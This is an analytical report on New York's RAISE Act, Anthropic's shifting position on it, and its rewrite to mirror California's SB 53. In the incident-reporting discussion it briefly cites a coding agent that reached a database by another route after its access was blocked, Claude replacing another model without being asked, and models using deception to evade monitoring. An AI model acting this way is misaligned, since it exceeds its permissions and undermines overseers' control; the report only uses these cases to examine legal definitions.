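# Anthropic's position on New York's RAISE Act, from concerns in June 2025 to support in December

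## The bill New York passed and where Anthropic stood

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York State law on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence models. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored it, and the legislature passed the first version (the "June text") in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 19 December 2025, after the sponsors had agreed to rewrite it. She signed the amended text, which replaced the June text, on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

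Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, is one of the few companies the law covers. In June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark said the company had concerns about the bill's drafting. In December the company supported the rewritten version. To judge whether Anthropic's views or the bill changed, readers need to know what the June text required and what Anthropic had already said it wanted from AI law.

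### What the June text required

In *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes (2025) presented the bill as a way to make existing promises binding. Many large AI companies had volunteered to write safety plans, but no law required them to do so.

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied only to "large developers," companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for training such models. A frontier model was one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computational operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. A smaller model also counted if the developer spent more than $5 million on computing to train it on a frontier model or its outputs, a method called knowledge distillation. Developers had to value their computing at average published cloud prices,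 so a company could not fall below the spending thresholds by using cheap chips of its own. The bill exempted universities doing academic research.

MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as the bill's likely targets. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, expected the bill to work as a national standard because it covered any frontier model operating even partly in New York.

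The bill's duties depended on the term "critical harm", which meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a developer's model had caused or materially enabled. The harm had to come about either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a model acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it. If the harm came about through a human wrongdoer's actions, the developer was responsible only if its own activities were a substantial factor, the wrongdoer's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented the harm.

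Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to implement a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the developer's protections against critical harm and its cybersecurity, explain its testing procedure in detail, and name senior staff responsible for compliance. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions allowed for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety, and send copies to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. On request, those officials could see a version with only the redactions required by federal law. The developer also had to review the protocol every year and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. "Deploy" covered a company's own use of a model as well as its release to others, with exceptions for training, evaluation and legal compliance.

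Two other provisions went beyond disclosure and record-keeping. A large developer had to implement "appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create such a risk. The bill's text did not make this ban depend on the developer's own judgment, although MultiState described it as applying to a model that the developer "determines" to be too dangerous. The bill also did not define "unreasonable". A company could conclude in good faith that its model was safe and still be sued by an attorney general who disagreed, and a court would then have to decide whether the risk was unreasonable.

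Developers also had 72 hours to report a safety incident, counted from when they learned of it or had facts enough to form a reasonable belief that it had happened. Critical harm was itself an incident, but so were four kinds of lesser event:

- a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request;
- the theft, escape or malicious use of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its outputs), or unauthorised access to them;
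- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a model.

Each of the four kinds of incident counted only if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Developers would therefore have had to report some incidents that had not yet harmed anyone.

The attorney general would enforce the bill and could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for any later one, depending on severity, along with a court order to stop the conduct. The bill gave private citizens no right to sue. The June text also had no right to cure, which would have given a company time to correct a violation before facing a penalty.

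Legislators changed the maximum fines from percentages to fixed amounts before passing the bill. The New York State Senate's first print, from 27 March 2025, capped fines at 5 per cent of what the developer had spent on computing for its frontier models, and 15 per cent for later violations. Both versions set the same maximums for a developer that had spent $200 million. The June text doubled the maximum for a developer just over the $100 million threshold and cut it to a fifth for one that had spent $1 billion.

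### Whether outside review survived

Accounts from the time disagree on whether the bill required a third party to review the safety plans. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, included this requirement in its summary of the bill, but MultiState reported that late amendments had removed it.

MultiState was right. The March version required each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, give that auditor unredacted material and publish the resulting report. The version that both houses passed, S6953-B, has no such section. It makes only minor references to third parties, such as the rule that test records must allow outsiders to replicate the tests, and doesn't require developers to bring them in. The same round of changes removed protections for employees who report dangers. According to MultiState, Bores explained that New York labour law already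 covered most if not all of that conduct.

### Why passage was not the end

Both houses passed the bill on 12 June 2025, but it was not delivered to Hochul until 9 December, according to Open States' *S 6953* (2025). A six-month gap is ordinary in New York. The state constitution gives a governor ten days after delivery, excluding Sundays, to act on a bill, or thirty if the legislature is out of session. By long-standing custom, the legislature holds a bill until the governor asks for it. Governors use this to put off contested decisions until the end of the year, as MultiState explained in June. For example, lawmakers passed a ban on non-compete agreements in June 2023, and Hochul waited until 22 December to call for it and veto it.

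The delay also gives the governor time to negotiate changes with the sponsor and legislative leaders. The governor then signs the bill as it passed and relies on the legislature to enact the changes in a separate bill, called a chapter amendment. No formal rule requires the legislature to do so, though MultiState knew of no legislature that had refused. The changes can be technical, or they can gut a bill. Hochul has used chapter amendments more than any of her predecessors, on roughly one bill in seven.

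Critics of the RAISE Act in June were therefore commenting on a text that the governor could still reopen, and she did. According to City & State New York (2025), her opening proposal copied SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, almost word for word. In her approval message, quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), she criticised the June text for imposing broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

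### Anthropic's policy that month

On 5 June 2025, a week before the vote, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a guest essay in The New York Times about the ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI in President Donald Trump's policy bill, which was then before the Senate. Amodei thought AI was moving far too fast for a moratorium that long. In a passage that Fortune (2025) quoted, he wrote that AI systems could fundamentally change the world within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off".

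Amodei wanted a federal transparency standard. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* (2025) reported that he proposed writing into law the kind of disclosure Anthropic already made under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own published safety rules. The public and legislators could then follow what the models were able to do and judge whether anything more was necessary. Until Congress acted, states could pass narrow disclosure rules, which the federal standard would then supersede.

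Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* read the essay as saying that a patchwork of state laws was better than no regulation, and argued that the resulting rules would shield Anthropic from competition. The argument has some merit, since a company that already publishes a safety plan has less to change when a law requires one. It is weaker against a bill like New York's, which did not apply to developers that had spent less than $100 million on training.

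Amodei explained the reasoning behind transparency-only regulation more fully in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, and that a detailed law written too early could create pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Disclosure, he argued, would produce the evidence for better-aimed rules later. This account is retrospective and comes from an essay in which he calls for binding regulation, but it fits what he asked for in 2025.

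The June text only partly matched that policy. Published protocols, incident reports and the ban on knowingly false statements are transparency measures, but the duty to implement safeguards and the ban on risky deployments are not. The bill also had no provision for deferring to a federal standard. The March print had acknowledged that federal law might pre-empt it, but the June text dropped that clause and made its duties cumulative with those under other laws. Dropping the clause probably had little legal effect, because valid federal law overrides state law either way, but developers still had no way to satisfy New York by meeting a federal requirement. Amodei's essay therefore gave reason to expect that Anthropic would like some of the bill and dislike the rest.

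Anthropic's record on the nearest precedent, California's frontier model safety bill SB 1047, was also mixed. In July 2024 it took a "support if amended" position (Anthropic, 2024). Legislators adopted many of its amendments and left out many others. That August, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill.

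### Five positions on a bill

"Concerns" and "support" are vague words, and the later argument about Anthropic depends on how one reads them. Asking what the company wants done with the bill helps clarify them.

- No position: the company asks for nothing. It stays silent or says it has not taken a side.
- Concerns: it names faults in the text without saying whether the bill should become law.
- Opposition: it wants the bill to fail. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) took this position on SB 1047 when it told Newsom that it opposed the bill as drafted and urged him to veto it.
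- Support for an amended version: it will back the bill if legislators make particular changes, as Anthropic offered in July 2024.
- Formal endorsement: it publicly backs a specific text in its own name, as Anthropic (2025) did for SB 53 that September.

These positions are easy to confuse. Axios reported Anthropic's "support if amended" letter on California's bill under a headline that described the company as not supporting it. The Benton Institute's *Leading AI company Anthropic does not support California's AI regulation bill* (2024) reproduced that headline. It was strictly correct, since the amendments had not yet been made, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean opposition. The August letter is harder to classify because it was more favorable than conditional support but expressed doubt that kept it short of an endorsement.

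Each position was also about a particular version of a bill. A company can have concerns about one version and endorse its replacement without contradicting itself, as long as the replacement addresses those concerns.

### Timeline

The amendment, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed as S8828, repealed all of the June text's provisions, put a new article in their place and changed the starting date. The June text was written to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was 19 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) dates Hochul's signature on the amendment to 27 March, so the June text seems to have been formally in force for about a week.

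Eight days before Hochul signed the original bill, Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York has gone ahead with the law anyway. Large developers must register with the state by 1 January 2027, and Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

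| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 June 2025 | The New York Times publishes Amodei's essay against the ten-year moratorium |
| 9 June 2025 | The RAISE Act reaches its final print, S6953-B |
| 12 June 2025 | Both houses pass the June text |
| June 2025 | Clark says Anthropic has concerns about the drafting |
| 8 September 2025 | Anthropic endorses California's SB 53 |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
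| 9 December 2025 | The legislature delivers the RAISE Act to Hochul |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump issues the executive order on state AI laws |
| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs the June text, with a rewrite agreed |
| December 2025 | Anthropic speaks in favour of the agreed version |
| 8 January 2026 | Gounardes introduces the amendment, S8828 |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs the amendment |

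## Jack Clark's objections in June 2025 and the replies

In the days after the legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, Jack Clark posted a thread about it on X. Anthropic had no official position on the bill, Clark wrote, but had given feedback on it, as it did on many state and federal bills. The text had improved and the company still had "some concerns". He listed four:

- Some key definitions were so broad or unclear that developers would find it difficult to know how to comply.
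- If the state thought a developer's safety plan was deficient, the developer might get no chance to correct it before enforcement began.
- The definition of a safety incident was too broad and the 72-hour deadline too short, so developers would over-report and lose sight of the serious problems.
- The state could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor, technical violations, which was "a real risk to smaller companies".

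Clark added that state bills should be "narrowly focused on transparency and not overly prescriptive", and that a single national rule would be best. Amodei had argued for the same policy in an essay the week before. In his four objections, Clark did not mention the parts of the June text that were furthest from that policy, the duty to implement safeguards and the ban on risky deployments. The first two objections matter most for those parts, though, because a developer can more easily tell whether it has published a document than whether its safeguards are "appropriate".

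Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, replied on X that Anthropic had repeatedly stressed how urgent these threats to public safety were, yet they seemed "surprisingly absent" from Clark's thread. He also called a fair amount of the thread "misleading and/or inflammatory".

### Unclear definitions

The bill relied heavily on the words "reasonable", "unreasonable" and "appropriate" without defining them. For example, a safety protocol had to describe "reasonable protections" that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm.

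A month before Clark's thread, Bores had defended this wording in *The RAISE Act*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview about an earlier draft of the bill. He said the law often asks what a reasonable person would do because legislators cannot specify every step in advance, and that the right steps for AI would change within months. He had received about as many comments asking for more specificity as for less. Encode, an advocacy group that supported the bill, made the same argument and added that industry itself would have opposed hyper-specific technical rules.

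Replying to another critic of the bill, the law professor Salib (2025) argued in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* that complaints about vague terms "tip easily into fully general objections", since every law has some vague terms. He also thought broad standards had an advantage over detailed rules in a field where nobody yet knew the best precautions.

That is a good defence of having a standard, but it doesn't make the standard easy to meet. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, was sympathetic to the bill, but he asked how a company would know that it had tested a model hard enough, when evaluators admit that better tools might reveal abilities their tests had missed. He also showed how small a dangerous risk could be. If a pandemic like COVID kills 10 million people, a model with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one has an expected toll of 100 deaths, the bill's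 threshold for critical harm. No developer could be 99.999 per cent confident about a system it only partly understood. Bores replied that companies would be making their own decisions about such large risks to society anyway. Earlier in the interview he had said that, as far as he could tell, no product on the market came near the threshold, so the bill would not restrict anything companies were then doing. That was reassuring about May 2025, but neither remark explained how the developer of a later model could tell whether its risk was reasonable.

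The way the bill's supporters described it is better evidence for Clark's objection. Bores told Labenz that the deployment ban was for companies whose "own tests" showed a danger, and Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, published that October, described the ban in the same way. The bill's text contained no such condition. In *RTFB*, the blogger thezvi read the bill clause by clause and strongly supported it, but took "deploying" to mean giving outsiders access to a model, when the definition also covered a developer's own use. If the sponsor and two careful readers all understood central duties more narrowly than the text defined them, a company's lawyers could fairly say that they didn't know what compliance required.

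Clark's objection was therefore sound, but it did not mean the bill should fail. It was also in tension with his request that state laws not be "overly prescriptive", because one way to make a safety duty clearer is to prescribe more. A law that only requires transparency avoids this problem, since it can specify exactly what developers must publish without requiring anyone to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. Clark seems to have wanted that kind of law, but it would not have achieved some of what Bores wanted.

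### No period to correct a safety plan

Clark wrote that it was "not clear" a developer would get an opportunity to fix a deficient plan. In fact, the June text included no right to cure. The attorney general could sue over any violation, including a protocol that described inadequate protections, without first giving notice or waiting for someone to be harmed.

Bores accepted the premise of the objection and defended leaving out a right to cure. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, and Bores thought that adding a right to cure would make it "effectively toothless" and could lead to uneven enforcement, which he considered a bad idea when the stakes were so high.

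Bores's argument against a right to cure is strong when the violation is a dangerous deployment. A developer that can always escape a penalty by fixing the problem after the state finds it has little financial reason to fix it sooner, and a correction does little good once a model has helped someone make a weapon. The argument is weaker when a published protocol leaves out a detail of the testing procedure, because giving the developer thirty days to add it does the public little harm and still gets the state the document it wanted. A right to cure limited to paperwork would have met most of Clark's concern without creating the problem Bores described, but neither of them proposed one in this exchange.

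The June text left some room for leniency. It allowed the attorney general to sue but did not require her to, so her office could have warned a developer informally. She could also have asked a court only to declare a plan deficient, without seeking a fine. But a developer could not have relied on her choosing either option.

### Safety incidents and the 72-hour deadline

Clark's summary of the third problem left out an important limit. An event that was not itself a critical harm counted only if it was evidence that the risk of critical harm had risen.

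Labenz had tested this definition on Bores with real cases. Users had reported that Anthropic's Claude, while editing their software, replaced an OpenAI model with Claude without being asked. A friend's coding agent had changed a database by another route after its access was blocked. Bores said such behaviour might meet the first part of the definition, but a developer would not have to report it unless it raised the risk of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. He said a janitor glimpsing some code because an employee forgot to log out would not count either, but China stealing the code would.

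Labenz then brought up Microsoft's launch of its Bing chatbot in India and a few other countries, apparently without the safety board approval it had agreed on with OpenAI. He asked whether a similar lapse with a more powerful model would count. Bores said it might, but probably not if the company had monitored the feature throughout and then switched it off. He stressed that his view was not binding and that the bill left much of this to the companies' judgment.

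These answers show that the definition was narrower than Clark suggested, but they don't remove the incentive to over-report. The bill set no minimum for the increase in risk, so read literally, it covered an event showing that a one-in-a-million danger was really two in a million. Most lawyers would advise a developer to report a borderline event, because reporting would take only some staff time and keeping quiet would risk a fine of up to $10 million.

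The staff time needed for a report depended on what it had to contain. Bores said that 72 hours was the deadline for reporting cyber incidents in the financial services industry, and that only a short initial report was necessary. The bill's text supports him on length, since it required the date, the reasons the event qualified, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Thezvi showed how short a report might be with a two-sentence sample, in which a developer reported that someone had gained unauthorised access to its model and that it was now more worried about future unauthorised access. The sample's length supports Bores, but its content supports Clark, because it mentions no increased risk of critical harm and so describes an event that the developer may not have had to report.

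Bores had the better argument on the deadline. The comparison with banks answers the complaint about breadth less well. Developers would have put most of the work into deciding whether a model's odd behaviour was evidence of a slightly higher chance of catastrophe, which is usually harder than recognising an intrusion into a bank's network.

### Fines and smaller companies

The fourth objection caused the most trouble, and it combined two claims.

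Clark's first objection was that the state could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor, technical violations. The bill's maximum fines applied to every duty in it, from the deployment ban to record-keeping, although penalties had to reflect the severity of the violation. Bores replied that courts typically reserve maximum fines for severe violations, and that it was "scaremongering" to suggest otherwise. Clark had not said that minor violations would bring the maximum, and a $2 million fine would be "multi-million" but only a fifth of the $10 million ceiling for a first violation. The bill also did not define what counted as a single violation, so a developer that broke two record-keeping rules might have faced the $30 million ceiling for the second. The bill allowed such a fine, but the severity rule made it unlikely.

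The second claim was that this put smaller companies at risk, which Bores singled out as misleading. He wrote that the bill applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on computing for the final training runs of frontier models, and that "an army of lobbyists" was falsely portraying it as a burden on startups.

Bores described the threshold accurately, but other people on both sides did not. The $100 million was a cumulative total across a company's frontier models, and the bill's definition of "compute cost" counted only each model's final training run. Salaries, experiments, abandoned runs and smaller models were therefore excluded. *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, a campaign page from the industry lobbying group American Innovators Network, correctly said that the total ran over a company's whole life, but it wrongly included "all of the research" and so wrongly concluded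 that "every startup will eventually be covered". The page also argued that cheaper training would bring in more companies, although cheaper training makes it harder to cross a threshold set in dollars.

The same page warned that the law applied to distilled models costing only $5 million. Such a model could count as a frontier model, but the bill placed its duties only on large developers, whose frontier models had to have cost $100 million in total. Bores explained to Labenz that a company could reach that total with 20 distillations at $5 million each. He had added the clause on distilled models in response to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose V3 model reportedly cost about $6 million to train. At that price, DeepSeek would have needed 17 qualifying models before the bill applied to it.

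| What the company has done | Large developer under the June text? |
|---|---|
| Trained one model above 10²⁶ operations for $120 million | Yes |
| Distilled one frontier model for $6 million | No |
| Distilled 20 models from frontier models for $5.1 million each | Yes, with a total of $102 million |
| Trained ten original models for $30 million each | No, because none is a frontier model |
| Bought the full intellectual property rights to a frontier model | Yes, whatever it has spent on training |

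The last row is an exception to what Bores wrote. A company that acquired all the rights to a frontier model, with the seller keeping none, became the large developer in the seller's place. A small company could in principle have bought a model cheaply from a failing company and taken on all the duties that came with it. Clark did not mention this, and few small companies were likely to be in that position.

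Clark's point about "smaller" companies is stronger for a company that spends heavily on computing but earns little, because its revenue is small next to Google's. Transformer noted that the bill would apply to developers that do large training runs without generating revenue, as Safe Superintelligence, led by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, was thought to be doing. Most of SB 53, by contrast, applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

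For a developer that had only just passed the threshold, a $10 million fine was 10 per cent of its total spending on final training runs, and a $30 million fine was 30 per cent. For a developer that had spent $1 billion, the same fines were 1 and 3 per cent. The percentage caps in the March version had avoided this imbalance. Clark could have made a good argument that the flat fines were hardest on the companies least able to pay.

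Even so, the argument would have concerned a handful of very well-funded companies. Salib judged the penalties "unlikely to be ruinous for covered firms", and a company that can raise $100 million for computing can probably survive a $10 million fine. Safe Superintelligence was also valuable enough that Meta reportedly tried to buy it.

The company might also have had few duties under the act. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, a December 2025 appeal to New Yorkers, said the act would not take effect for the company if it never deployed a model. That is nearly right, except that the duty to report safety incidents did not depend on deployment. Even so, the bill covered only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

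Clark's claim that the bill was "a real risk to smaller companies" was wrong if "smaller companies" means startups, as most people will assume, because the June text exempted practically all of them. He did not make the narrower, defensible claim that the bill was a risk to developers with high computing costs and no income.

### How people used the thread

Clark made his remarks during a lobbying campaign against the bill. Later that June, Transformer's newsletter *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* listed them alongside calls for a veto from two industry groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The Chamber of Progress had called the bill "an eviction notice" for New York's AI startups. The newsletter also reported Bores's allegation that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was calling members of Congress to get them to speak out against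 the bill. Clark had not asked for a veto, but his comment about smaller companies was close to the lobbyists' main argument.

Transformer found that by October the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York that year. It had also spent more than $100,000 since the start of June on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other state bills. In some of its Facebook advertisements, the network told New Yorkers that the act was bad for startups.

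Opponents of the bill could also cite Clark's criticism. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* introduced it with the words "Even Anthropic's Jack Clark" and noted that his company had openly supported regulation. It reported his complaint about definitions accurately, but it also credited him with a warning about arbitrary enforcement by regulators, which was not among his four objections. It made errors about the bill as well, describing an annual independent review that legislators had already removed and putting the threshold for critical harm at 100 million people instead of 100.

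The harshest criticism came from people who wanted stricter rules. In June, Mikhail Samin, who writes about AI safety, accused Anthropic of "opposing and misrepresenting" the bill and urged its staff to stop working on making models more capable. In November 2025, in a long post arguing that Anthropic was untrustworthy, he wrote that Clark had "publicly lied". He argued that Clark's remark about smaller companies was false because the $100 million threshold excluded all but a few frontier developers, and that Clark would have known this.

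Samin was right in substance about the threshold. His charge that Clark lied is harder to establish, because it depends on what Clark knew and meant. Anthropic had given feedback on the bill, so Clark probably knew about the threshold, but he may have been thinking of the smallest frontier developers or may have written carelessly. "Opposing" was also too strong, because Anthropic had listed concerns but taken no official position.

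Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, criticized the November post as a whole. He agreed that it gathered evidence of "various shady things", but thought much of it was uncharitable and that Samin had not made clear what standard he was holding Anthropic to. He advised readers to treat it roughly as a collection of links and ignore most of the narrative around them. Ngo did not address the RAISE claim, so his criticism is not evidence that Samin had the threshold wrong.

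Neither Clark nor Anthropic appears to have publicly answered Bores or Samin about smaller companies. Amodei has since addressed the subject more generally, writing on X in August 2026 that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies while giving smaller competitors an advantage, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). An article in Lawfare noted that he has also named the RAISE Act and SB 53 as examples of laws that spare smaller companies. He probably meant the rewritten act, but the June text also had a spending threshold that spared them.

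## How the bill was rewritten and which objections that met

Hochul sent her proposed changes to the legislature on Tuesday 9 December 2025, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. They replaced the whole June text with SB 53, almost word for word. The negotiations therefore started from a law that Anthropic had endorsed three months earlier.

### What SB 53 requires

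SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), divides developers into two groups. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer". It must publish a short transparency report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents and not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading control.

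A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the developer tests for dangerous abilities, decides whether its safeguards are adequate, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased weights. Every three months, the developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of its models. Employees who assess these risks have legal protection if they report dangers.

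Under SB 53, each large developer writes its own safety standard, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for breaking that standard. The law does not set a level of safety that a model must reach.

### From the proposal to the amended text

The journalist Lapowsky broke the story of Hochul's proposal in the Transformer article *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. One source summed up Hochul's message as "Take it or leave it". Another suggested that signing this version would differ little from vetoing the bill, since the large developers already had the same duties in California. New York's attorney general could also punish violations, but the companies would have almost nothing new to do.

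The sponsors won some changes before Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that they restored the 72-hour deadline, which Hochul had wanted to extend to 15 days. They also secured a new oversight office and stronger wording on safety plans. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each risk, whereas under SB 53 it must describe how it "approaches" them. The sponsors could not restore the spending threshold or the ban on risky deployments.

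The amended text, which Hochul signed in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's SB 53. It also requires large frontier developers to register every two years, name their main owners and pay a share of the new office's costs. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) found no such charge in SB 53 or in earlier versions of the RAISE Act.

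The office, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), is part of the Department of Financial Services. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that its first full-time employee, the technology lawyer Marc Gilman, became deputy director in September 2026. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to EconoTimes. Enforcement has not started, so nobody yet knows how strictly the state will apply the law.

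| | June text | SB 53 | Amended text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| What developers must report | Safety incidents, including some that only raise the risk of harm | Critical safety incidents, mostly after harm | Same as SB 53 |
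| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Right to cure | No | No | No |
| Ban on risky deployments | Yes | No | No |
| Distilled models | Covered if computing cost over $5 million | Covered only above 10²⁶ operations | Same as SB 53 |
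| Who receives incident reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT |
| New protection for whistleblowers | No | Yes | No |

The rewrite made the law stricter in one respect. The June text covered "critical harm," which began at 100 deaths or serious injuries, while the rewritten law covers "catastrophic risk," which begins at 51.

### Why the trigger matters more than the deadline

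The change from "safety incident" to "critical safety incident" matters much more than the 72-hour deadline, which the sponsors presented as one of their main gains. Stolen model weights are the clearest example.

Suppose a thief copies the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The thief can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the developer can no longer switch it off. Even before anyone was harmed, the theft would very probably have been evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, as the June text required, so the developer would have had 72 hours to tell the state.

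Under SB 53 and the amended text, theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Until then, the developer doesn't have to report the theft. If someone uses the stolen model to release a pathogen a year later, the developer must report within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, but by then the authorities have lost a year they could have spent looking for the thief. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger wouldn't require an earlier report, because it applies only to critical safety incidents.

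The San Francisco Public Press (2026) traced this wording to a late amendment to SB 53. Gounardes's spokesman, Billy Richling, told the paper that the sponsors had written their own provision on stolen weights to "close a loophole" in California's approach. Gounardes later accepted the California wording in the December negotiations. The paper slightly overstated the June text's reporting duty by calling it unconditional, since the text required evidence, but it was right about how much the change removed.

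Lapowsky wrote that the new language required disclosure only after harm had occurred, which is right except in one case. A developer must report a model that uses deception to get around its controls or monitoring if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. This requirement doesn't cover deception in a test designed to provoke it.

### Clark's objections against the amended text

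The rewrite mostly met Clark's complaint about unclear definitions. It removed the duties that were hardest to interpret, which were to implement "appropriate safeguards" and to avoid "unreasonable risk". It also changed "deploy" to mean making a model available to outsiders, which is how some readers had misread the June text. Some vague terms remain, such as "foreseeable and material risk", but a developer can now judge its compliance largely against a framework it wrote itself. Hochul's stated reason for the rewrite was that the June text lacked "adequate specificity". That is close to Clark's objection, but it does not show that she took it from him.

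The rewrite did not give developers a right to cure, which Bores had argued would make the law toothless. The New York State Senate's text of the amendment allows the attorney general to sue over a deficient framework without giving the company time to fix it. Only DIGIT's own penalties, such as $1,000 a day for failing to register, require notice and a hearing first.

The missing right to cure matters less than it did in June. Under the June bill, the attorney general could have challenged a developer's protocol because its protections were not "reasonable". She can now fine a large developer if its framework omits a required topic or lacks detail, or if the company does not follow it. The amended text also excuses false statements about risk that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which has no right to cure either, so the company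 evidently didn't consider the omission a reason to withhold support.

On incident reporting, Clark got the narrower definition he wanted but not a longer deadline. The narrower definition makes the deadline easier to meet, since a developer can usually recognise an injury much faster than a small rise in risk. A developer may still struggle to decide whether a deceptive model has "materially" increased catastrophic risk, but is under much less pressure to report every borderline event. The rewrite therefore met the more important half of his objection, although it also removed the early warnings that the June text was meant to provide.

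The rewritten bill almost completely met the objection about fines and smaller companies. The maximum fines fell by 90 per cent, to $1 million and $3 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large frontier developer, those fines are 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue. A multimillion-dollar fine for repeated paperwork failures remains possible in theory, but the court must still consider severity.

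Defining large developers by revenue instead of computing costs also excluded companies that spend heavily on training but earn little, for which Clark's warning had been most defensible. These companies must still publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, but the attorney general can seek fines under the act only from large frontier developers. A company with little revenue could therefore fail to report a death caused by its model without facing such a fine.

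The amended text also gives some smaller developers new duties. The June text applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million, but the new definition of a frontier developer has no cost threshold. If computing becomes cheap enough for a company to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations for $40 million, it will have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. These duties are light, but they make it harder to describe the rewrite simply as relief for small companies.

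### The largest cut

The largest change was removing the ban on risky deployments. Clark had not objected to the ban, but removing it fits his request for transparency-only regulation. Counting only which of his four objections were met would therefore understate how far the bill moved towards Anthropic's preferred policy.

The amended text replaces the ban with a weak substitute. A large developer's framework must describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, and the developer must follow that framework. If a company promises not to release a model without a particular safeguard and then does so, the attorney general can seek a fine, but the state can't require the framework itself to be good. The company can also change the promise before releasing the model, and it has thirty days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons.

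### Who pressed for the rewrite

For months, industry groups had wanted New York to follow California. Dayen reported in The American Prospect that a representative of Tech:NYC, which lobbies for the city's technology companies, had told The New York Times that the group wanted the RAISE Act to be more like California's law. Tech:NYC and the venture capitalist Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, had both recently held fundraisers for Hochul. Lapowsky's sources, however, said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's, and that Hochul's proposal went beyond what the group had asked for. After the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy".

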